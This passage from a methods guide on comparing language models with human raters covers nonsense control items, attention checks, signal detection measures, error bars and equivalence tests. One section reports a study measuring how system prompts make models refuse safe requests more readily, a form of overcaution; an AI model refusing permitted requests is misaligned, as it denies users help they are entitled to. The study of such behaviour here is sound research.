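A human score on the real items shows how well people do, but not why. To compare how removing meaning from a sentence affects people and the model, the evaluator needs human ratings of the nonsense as well as the aphorisms. Similarly, when the evaluator withholds part of the input, such as the X-rays in the comparison with radiology residents, the evaluator also needs human scores without that part.

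A model can answer the same question with and without its passage in separate sessions, but a person who has read the passage will remember it. To avoid this problem, the evaluator can divide the items into two halves, A and B. One group of people gets A complete and B with the passages removed, and the other group gets the reverse. Every item then appears in both conditions, but nobody sees the same item twice.

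For the critic, each person can rate both aphorisms and nonsense, in a random order, because these are different sentences. The raters should not be the people who screened the nonsense. Screening removed any sentence those people found meaningful, so reusing their ratings as the human result would make people look better at spotting nonsense than they are.

The role is harder to match, because telling someone "You are a literary critic" doesn't make them one. The evaluator could still test whether playing the part makes people more generous by asking one group to rate the sentences as a literary critic would and another group to rate them without a role. If both people and the model rate nonsense more generously in the role, the effect isn't unique to the model.

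### Attention checks and exclusions

Nonsense also helps identify participants who aren't paying attention. In *Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgments*, Golan, Siegelman and colleagues (2022) asked people which of two sentences they were more likely to encounter in the world. They included sentences with shuffled words as an attention check, and replaced 21 of 100 participants. If they had kept those people, the human answers would have looked much more random.

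Dentella and colleagues used a similar check in the grammar study. Participants saw "The new door is red" and "Red is new door the" five times each. The researchers excluded anyone who answered any of these ten checks incorrectly, which removed 14 people and left 80. This rule is strict enough that a careful person who pressed the wrong key on 1% of trials would have about a 10% chance of being excluded.

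The exclusion rule also overlaps with the skill being tested. The study measured how well people reject ungrammatical sentences, and it excluded people who failed to reject a scrambled one. This must have raised the human score somewhat, since the study didn't exclude any models for their answers. The effect is probably small because the scrambled sentence is so easy to reject, and the study does need to exclude inattentive people. A better attention check would be unrelated to grammar, such as an instruction to press a particular key.

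In the comprehension study, only two people failed the checks, which asked, for example, whether a red door was red. The proportion of people excluded therefore depends heavily on the check. The evaluator should fix the exclusion rule before collecting data, report the human results with and without the exclusions, give the model the same checks, and report any that it fails.

### Participants who use AI

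A human comparison group doesn't measure human performance if the answers come from a language model. Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, had crowdworkers summarize research abstracts and estimated that 33–46% of them used a language model for the task. That was a single writing task, and workers have less reason to cheat when they only have to click on a number. But language models have become much better and more widely available since then.

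Attention checks offer little protection against automated participants. Westwood (2025), in *The potential existential threat of large language models to online survey research*, built one that passed nearly all standard checks. A shuffled sentence catches a bored person who clicks at random, but a current model will recognize it easily.

The risk that online participants will use AI is greatest in studies with difficult questions, written answers and a bonus for accuracy, which are also the studies where evaluators most want a good human score. Evaluators can block pasting, record how long people take and whether they leave the page, and ask about AI use at the end with a promise that the answer won't affect pay. None of these measures is reliable alone. The strongest check is to test a smaller group in person, under supervision, and see whether the online group's results are similar.

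Web access is now a problem for the same reason. Search engines often show an answer written by a language model above the results, so it is difficult to give a group web access without AI. The experts in McCaslin and colleagues' invented example may use the internet but not AI assistants. To enforce that rule now, the evaluator would probably need to supply a restricted browser or a fixed collection of documents.

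### What an average hides

An average human rating of 4 for an aphorism could mean that everyone found it moderately meaningful, or that half the readers gave it a 1 and the other half a 7. A model that gives it a 4 matches the average in both cases, but in the second case no reader gave that rating. Evaluators should publish the distribution of the ratings along with the average.

Averages also hide how much individuals differ in accuracy. In the comprehension study, 51 of the 400 people answered every question correctly. Dentella and colleagues compared these 51 with GPT-4, the best of the seven models, and concluded that the best model does worse than the best people.

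This comparison favours the people, because they had 400 chances to produce a perfect score and the models had only seven. Each person also gave only 60 answers, compared with 240 for each model. Someone who answers correctly 97% of the time, with mistakes at random, has about a 16% chance of a perfect score over 60 answers and less than a 0.1% chance over 240. People tend to repeat their answer to the same question, so their mistakes are not random, but they still have an advantage. With a score of 83%, GPT-4 would probably have lost a fair comparison too. It would be fairer to report the percentage of people the model beats on the same items.

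Disagreement between people also limits how well any model can match them. Golan and colleagues call this limit the noise ceiling. To measure it, they had ten people judge each set of sentence pairs and tested how well each person's choices matched those predicted from the other nine. If nine people can predict the tenth only 80% of the time, a model that also reaches 80% is doing about as well as it could.

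Golan and colleagues tested how well nine older models predicted people's choices between paired sentences. On randomly chosen pairs from Reddit, the models did not differ significantly, and even a simple table of two-word frequencies did quite well. When the researchers instead chose pairs on which two models disagreed, most of the models fell below the noise ceiling. Across all trials, GPT-2 was the closest to people but still fell short. A model can therefore appear to match people because the items are too easy to reveal a difference.

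### What to report

Wei and colleagues reviewed 115 human baselines and concluded that existing methods are neither rigorous enough nor documented well enough to robustly measure differences between people and models. Claims of "super-human" performance often rest on such baselines. The review includes a checklist for designing and reporting human baselines.

STREAM is a similar standard for companies that test their models for dangerous chemical and biological capabilities. McCaslin and colleagues developed it in consultation with 23 experts from government, civil society, academia and AI companies. For human comparison groups, it has two levels:

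| Subject | Minimum | Also needed for full credit |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Their number and qualifications, including the field of any experts | How the researchers recruited them |
| Results | Suitable summary statistics | Uncertainty, the reason for choosing those statistics, and any important differences from the model's test |
| Conditions | Time allowed and tools available | Incentives, and the time people typically spent on a question |
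| No human group | The reason, and another way to interpret the score | Details supporting the reason, and the case for and against the alternative |

The requirements are modest, and nearly all would be useful for an ordinary language benchmark. They concern only reporting, so a company could meet them with a badly designed comparison, but readers could then see what was wrong with it.

Academic conferences require less reporting. *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (2026) compares the checklists of two leading conferences, ACL and NeurIPS, with 22 common concerns about evaluation. Both checklists include questions about the instructions and pay that human participants received, but neither has a specific question about 14 of the 22 concerns. An evaluator who wants readers to trust a human comparison has to report the rest voluntarily, including which control conditions people took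 and how those who failed the attention checks scored.

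## Calculating the contrasts and reading the results

Suppose the evaluator has now run the literary critic through the main conditions. The model has rated 50 aphorisms and 50 nonsense sentences from 1 to 7, once as a critic and once without a role, and a group of non-expert readers has rated the same sentences. The average ratings below are invented:

| Who rated | Aphorisms | Nonsense | Contrast |
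|---|---|---|---|
| Model, critic role | 6.0 | 5.2 | 0.8 |
| Model, no role | 5.1 | 4.3 | 0.8 |
| Non-expert readers, no role | 5.0 | 2.1 | 2.9 |

The role's effect on discrimination is the difference between the model's two contrasts:

(6.0 − 5.2) − (5.1 − 4.3) = 0

The critic role raised the ratings of both aphorisms and nonsense by 0.9, so it didn't improve the model's ability to distinguish them. The critic's 6.0 for real aphorisms would have been badly misleading on its own, because the critic also gave nonsense a 5.2, which is higher than the readers' rating of the real aphorisms.

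The gap between the model and the readers, both without a role, is 2.9 − 0.8 = 2.1 points. It comes from the nonsense, which the model rated 2.2 points higher than the readers did. Their ratings of the aphorisms differed by only 0.1, so an evaluator who tested only aphorisms would have concluded that the model judges meaning about as well as people do.

Real models have produced both patterns. In *Large Language Models are biased to overestimate profoundness*, GPT-4 rated mundane, motivational and pseudo-profound statements higher than people did, and the size of this bias did not differ significantly between the three types. This resembles the uniform shift from the critic role. Most of the other models had a larger bias for pseudo-profound statements, or a bias only for them, which resembles the invented gap between the model and the readers.

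### Hits, false alarms and d′

A contrast in rating points depends on how the model uses the scale. A model that gives every aphorism a 5 and every nonsense sentence a 4 has a contrast of only one point, yet it never confuses the two. To measure confusion directly, the evaluator can ask whether each sentence is meaningful, yes or no. A yes to an aphorism is a hit, and a yes to nonsense is a false alarm. Signal detection theory, which separates how well a judge distinguishes two things from which answer the judge prefers, combines the two rates:

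d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% about −1. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the model without a role says yes to 90% of the aphorisms and 60% of the nonsense, and the readers say yes to 85% and 15%:

| | Hits | False alarms | Calculation | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
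| Model | 90% | 60% | 1.28 − 0.25 | 1.03 |
| Readers | 85% | 15% | 1.04 − (−1.04) | 2.07 |

The model has more hits than the readers but only half their d′, because it also answers yes to more of the nonsense sentences. Under the usual assumptions, the model's d′ of 1.03 means it would rate a randomly chosen aphorism as more meaningful than a randomly chosen nonsense sentence 77% of the time. For the readers, the figure is 93%.

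The preference for one answer has its own measure, the criterion:

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

A negative c means a tendency to say yes. The model's c is −0.77 and the readers' is 0. If the critic role raised the model's hit rate to 96% and its false-alarm rate to 77%, the gap between them would shrink from 30 points to 19. But d′ would be practically unchanged at 1.01 while c would fall to −1.24, so the role would have changed only how readily the model says yes.

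Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, found something similar when they gave 13 models safe and unsafe requests under system prompts with different priorities. They counted refusing an unsafe request as a hit and refusing a safe one as a false alarm. All 13 models refused more readily under prompts that emphasized refusing than under prompts that emphasized answering. The effects on d′ were smaller and varied between models. The models also refused more readily when the instructions were more explicit, while the average d′ barely changed (2.36, 2.35 and 2.41 at three levels of explicitness).

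Some of these d′ values are not very reliable. The three proprietary models answered only 28 to 30 requests each. A small model, Llama 3.1 8B, made the first classification of every reply, and one human rater agreed with the final labels on 68.6% of 105 replies from the proprietary models. Gupta and Tanwisuth also count a clarifying question as a failure to refuse, so a prompt that encourages questions can lower d′ even if the model still detects harmful requests just as well.

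### When d′ misleads

The formula fails when a rate is 0% or 100%, because z is then infinite. A common correction, which Gupta and Tanwisuth use, adds 0.5 to the number of yes answers and 1 to the number of items. A model that says yes to all 50 aphorisms then gets a hit rate of 50.5/51, or 99.0%. With 50 sentences of each kind, the highest possible d′ is about 4.7, which may understate the ability of a model that reaches it.

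A simple d′ also assumes that the evidence the model responds to varies equally for both kinds of item. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) tested this on models' confidence in their answers and found slopes of 0.52 to 0.84, where equal variation would give 1. With a slope of 0.6, raising false alarms from 60% to 77% would lower d′ by about 0.2 even if the model's ability to discriminate did not change. A small change in d′ is therefore weak evidence of a change in discrimination when the criterion has moved a long way.

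The criterion can also include a bias toward the word "yes" or "no". *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) asked models whether to take an action, such as using a tool, and then reversed the question ("Is using the tool a mistake?"). In four of the 16 models tested, a bias toward one answer word seems to explain most of the apparent caution. To check the critic for this bias, the evaluator can ask "Is this sentence meaningless?" in half of the trials.

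Graded ratings can show that a model distinguishes between categories even when its yes-or-no answers hide this. In pilot work for *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026), four commercial models judged whether a person or an AI had written short German chat messages. Claude Opus 4.6 labelled at most 16% of the AI messages as AI-written. But its confidence ratings ranked AI messages above human ones 69% to 90% of the time, depending on the prompt, where chance is 50%. The model was strongly biased toward answering "human", but it could often distinguish the two.

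GPT-5.4-mini's confidence ratings got the order right only 20% to 34% of the time. A preference for one answer can't explain this because, as Laubrock points out, such a preference affects all the texts alike. A result below chance means the model is using some cue the wrong way round. If the literary critic's d′ were negative, the evaluator might check whether the model treats obscurity as depth.

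### How precise the contrasts are

The contrast of 0.8 comes from 100 sentences, and other sentences would have produced a different figure. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the items in a test as a random sample from all the items the evaluator could have used. The standard error of an average is then the standard deviation of the item scores divided by the square root of the number of items.

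Suppose that the ratings of individual aphorisms and of individual nonsense sentences each have a standard deviation of 1.2 points. (All the standard deviations and correlations for the critic are invented.) The standard error is 1.2/√50 = 0.17 for each average and √(0.17² + 0.17²) = 0.24 for their difference. The 95% interval for the difference is 0.8 ± 1.96 × 0.24, or about 0.3 to 1.3. The model seems to distinguish aphorisms from nonsense, but far less than the readers do.

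If the model rates each sentence 20 times, the evaluator has 2,000 ratings but still only 100 sentences. If repeated ratings of the same sentence vary with a standard deviation of 0.6, treating all 2,000 as independent would give a standard error of 0.06, a quarter of the correct one. Miller recommends averaging the repeated answers to each item and calculating the standard error from those averages.

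Repeating each question still reduces the variance, but only up to a limit. In one of Miller's examples, where answers are either right or wrong and difficulty is evenly spread, two answers per question reduce the variance by a third, four reduce it by half, and no number can reduce it by more than two-thirds. He advises against trying to get the same effect by lowering the model's temperature, the setting that controls randomness, because this changes the model's behaviour and can increase the differences between items.

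*A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) warns against treating one model's answers as independent observations. Twenty answers from one model provide no evidence about other models, and they are not equivalent to answers from twenty readers, who differ in education, taste and patience.

*Large Language Models are biased to overestimate profoundness* correctly averages 20 repetitions for each statement in its main comparison. But its regression of human ratings on model ratings has 939 degrees of freedom for only 50 statements. It seems to have counted each statement about twenty times, which would make the correlation with human ratings look more certain than it is.

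### Pairing, wordings and clusters

The model rated the same sentences with and without the role, so the evaluator should calculate the change for each sentence and then average the changes. This removes the differences between sentences that affect both conditions equally. Miller gives the standard error of a paired difference as:

SE(A − B) = √(SE(A)² + SE(B)² − 2r × SE(A) × SE(B))

where r is the correlation between the two sets of scores. If r is 0.8, the standard error of the role's effect on the aphorisms falls from 0.24 to 0.11. The role's effect on discrimination, which compares the change for aphorisms with the change for nonsense, becomes 0 ± 0.30. Without pairing it would be 0 ± 0.67.

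Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives an example from HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. With one answer per problem and no pairing, the difference between two models that each solve about half the problems must be 11 points to be significant. With pairing and averaging over repeated answers, a difference of 2 to 4 points is enough for a typical pair of models.

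More sentences can't remove the error that comes from using a single wording of the instruction. As Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, shows, this part of the variance shrinks only with the number of wordings. Suppose the critic's contrast varies between equally reasonable wordings with a standard deviation of 0.4:

| Sentences of each kind | Wordings | Answers needed | Standard error | 95% interval around 0.8 |
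|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 100 | 0.47 | −0.1 to 1.7 |
| 500 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.41 | 0.0 to 1.6 |
| 50 | 5 | 500 | 0.30 | 0.2 to 1.4 |

Five wordings with 50 sentences give a more precise result than one wording with 500, from half as many answers. (The last interval should really be wider, because five wordings are too few to estimate their spread well.)

How much wording matters depends on the test. *From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2025) describes an experiment in which relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)" reversed many of the moral preferences that researchers had found in GPT models. But when Messing analysed a safety benchmark that uses models as judges, wording accounted for less than 0.5% of the variance and the choice of judge for 43.8%. A pilot with a few wordings and a few judges will show which to vary more.

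If the evaluator writes five nonsense versions of each aphorism, the five share a sentence pattern and will tend to get similar ratings, so they aren't independent. Clustered standard errors account for this by treating each group of related items as the independent unit. On DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, Miller found that the clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one. Evaluators who estimate uncertainty by resampling should resample whole groups, as *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does with the paraphrases of each question. *evalci* (2026) describes a Python library that handles paired and clustered comparisons.

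The evaluator should choose the main contrasts before collecting any data. Sixteen prompts can form 120 pairs, and if none of them differed, about six would be significant at the 5% level by chance. For the critic, two contrasts are enough, the role's effect on discrimination and the gap between the model and the readers. *A validity-guided workflow* recommends correcting even a small planned set of tests, for example with Holm's method. With two contrasts, this method compares the smaller p-value with 0.025 and, if it is below that, compares the larger one with 0.05.

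The whole procedure is also worth checking on a comparison with no real effect. The evaluator can collect two batches of answers with the same prompt and analyse them as if they came from different conditions. If this often produces a significant contrast, the standard errors are too small.

### "No significant difference" does not mean "the same"

Suppose the model's contrast had been 0.3 instead of 0.8, with a 95% interval of −0.17 to 0.77. The difference would not be significant, but that wouldn't show that the model can't tell aphorisms from nonsense, because the interval includes contrasts of up to 0.77, more than a quarter of the readers' 2.9. The test would be too small to settle the question, and *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) notes that nothing is detectable in a small enough evaluation.

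In very large tests, by contrast, effects far too small to matter become statistically significant, as *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) notes about tests with more than 11,000 paired trials.

To show that a difference is negligible, the evaluator needs an equivalence test. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, describes the standard version, which has three steps:

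1. Before seeing the data, decide and justify the smallest difference that would matter.
2. Calculate the 90% interval for the difference. (The procedure consists of two one-sided tests at 5% each, which corresponds to a 90% interval and not the usual 95%.)
3. Claim equivalence only if the whole interval lies within the chosen margin on both sides of zero.

For the critic, a reasonable margin might be 0.3 points, about a tenth of the contrast readers showed in a pilot. The 90% interval for the role's effect on discrimination is −0.25 to 0.25, so the evaluator can say that any effect is smaller than the margin.

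This was a lucky result. Even if the role truly had no effect, a study of this size would pass the test only about a quarter of the time, because the estimate must fall within 0.05 of zero. To pass four times in five, the evaluator would need about 110 sentences of each kind.

The equivalence margin is a matter of judgment, so readers need to see the reasons for it. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) uses 3 points on a 100-point scale, about a fifth of a standard deviation, and also reports results for margins of 5 and 7. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) calculates the smallest margins its data could support, presents them only as limits on how large an effect could be, and treats one as inconclusive because it is too wide. This is more honest than choosing a margin after seeing the results and then claiming equivalence.

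A comparison with people also needs an equivalence test. In *Large Language Models are biased to overestimate profoundness*, showing GPT-4 a few example ratings lowered its ratings of pseudo-profound statements to a level "not significantly different" from human ones. The examples clearly helped, but the study didn't run an equivalence test, so the remaining gap could be large enough to matter.

### What each pattern of results permits

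The table covers the main combinations of ratings. "High" and "low" are shorthand, and the evaluator should use the contrasts and their intervals to decide which row applies.

| Model's ratings | Human ratings | Conclusion the results permit | Next test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both high | Both high | The items or the question may be at fault, since people behave the same way | Ask new readers what each nonsense sentence could mean |
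| Both high | Only real items high | The model's high ratings of real items are not evidence that it recognizes meaning | Try random strings, flat sentences and other roles to find what produces the ratings |
| Only real items high | Only real items high | The model separates these two sets much as people do, though perhaps by a different cue | Rate the aphorisms in flat prose, and trivial thoughts in polished prose |
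| Only real items high | Both high or both low | The model responds to a difference that the readers ignore or can't see | Use new items matched for word frequency, and add expert readers |
| Both low | Both low | The real items may be poor, or the instruction too strict | Add sentences that nearly everyone finds meaningful |
| Both low | Only real items high | The model misses the meaning, uses the scale harshly or objects to the task | Read the answers, count the pushback and calculate d′ |

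The invented critic belongs in the second row. Removing the role lowered the model's rating of nonsense from 5.2 to 4.3, still more than twice the readers' 2.1, so most of the gap between the model and the readers remained without the role. The best next test is random strings, because high ratings for them would suggest that the model tends to give high numbers regardless of grammar or style.

The evaluator should also look at the ratings of individual sentences before choosing a row. If half the nonsense sentences got a 7 and the rest a 1 or a 2, the highly rated ones may share a feature, such as an abstract noun or a familiar rhythm. The evaluator could then design a more specific control to test that feature.

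For tests with right answers, the contrasts use accuracies instead of ratings, and evaluators can report a chance-corrected ratio alongside the plain contrast. The same rows apply, except that "low" means close to chance.

### What to disclose about the control conditions

Published scores often lack the details needed to interpret them. EvalEval Coalition's *Evaluation Cards*, a project that collects model evaluations, lists prompts and the settings for generating text among the things that reports routinely leave out. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science asks evaluators who refine a prompt over several rounds to record what they changed, why, and how the results moved. A report that uses control checks should include:

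- the full text of every prompt, including the system prompt, with the parts that differ between conditions marked
- every role and wording the evaluator tried, including those dropped, and how the evaluator chose the rest
- all the control items, how the evaluator made and screened them, and how many failed the screening
- the exact model version, the dates of the test, the temperature, the number of answers per item, and whether each answer came from a new session
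- the scoring rule, the amount of pushback in each condition, and the contrasts under any other reasonable way of counting it
- the average and the distribution of scores in every condition, since a contrast of 0.8 can come from 6.0 and 5.2 or from 2.0 and 1.2
- for yes-or-no tasks, the hit and false-alarm rates as well as d′, and any correction for rates of 0% or 100%
- an interval for each contrast, and what it treats as the independent unit (sentences, groups of sentences, wordings or people)
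- which contrasts the evaluator planned in advance, and the margin for any claim of equivalence, with the reason for it and the date of the decision
- which control conditions the human group took, along with the details that the checklists for human baselines require
- the score for each item in each condition, so that other researchers can recalculate the contrasts
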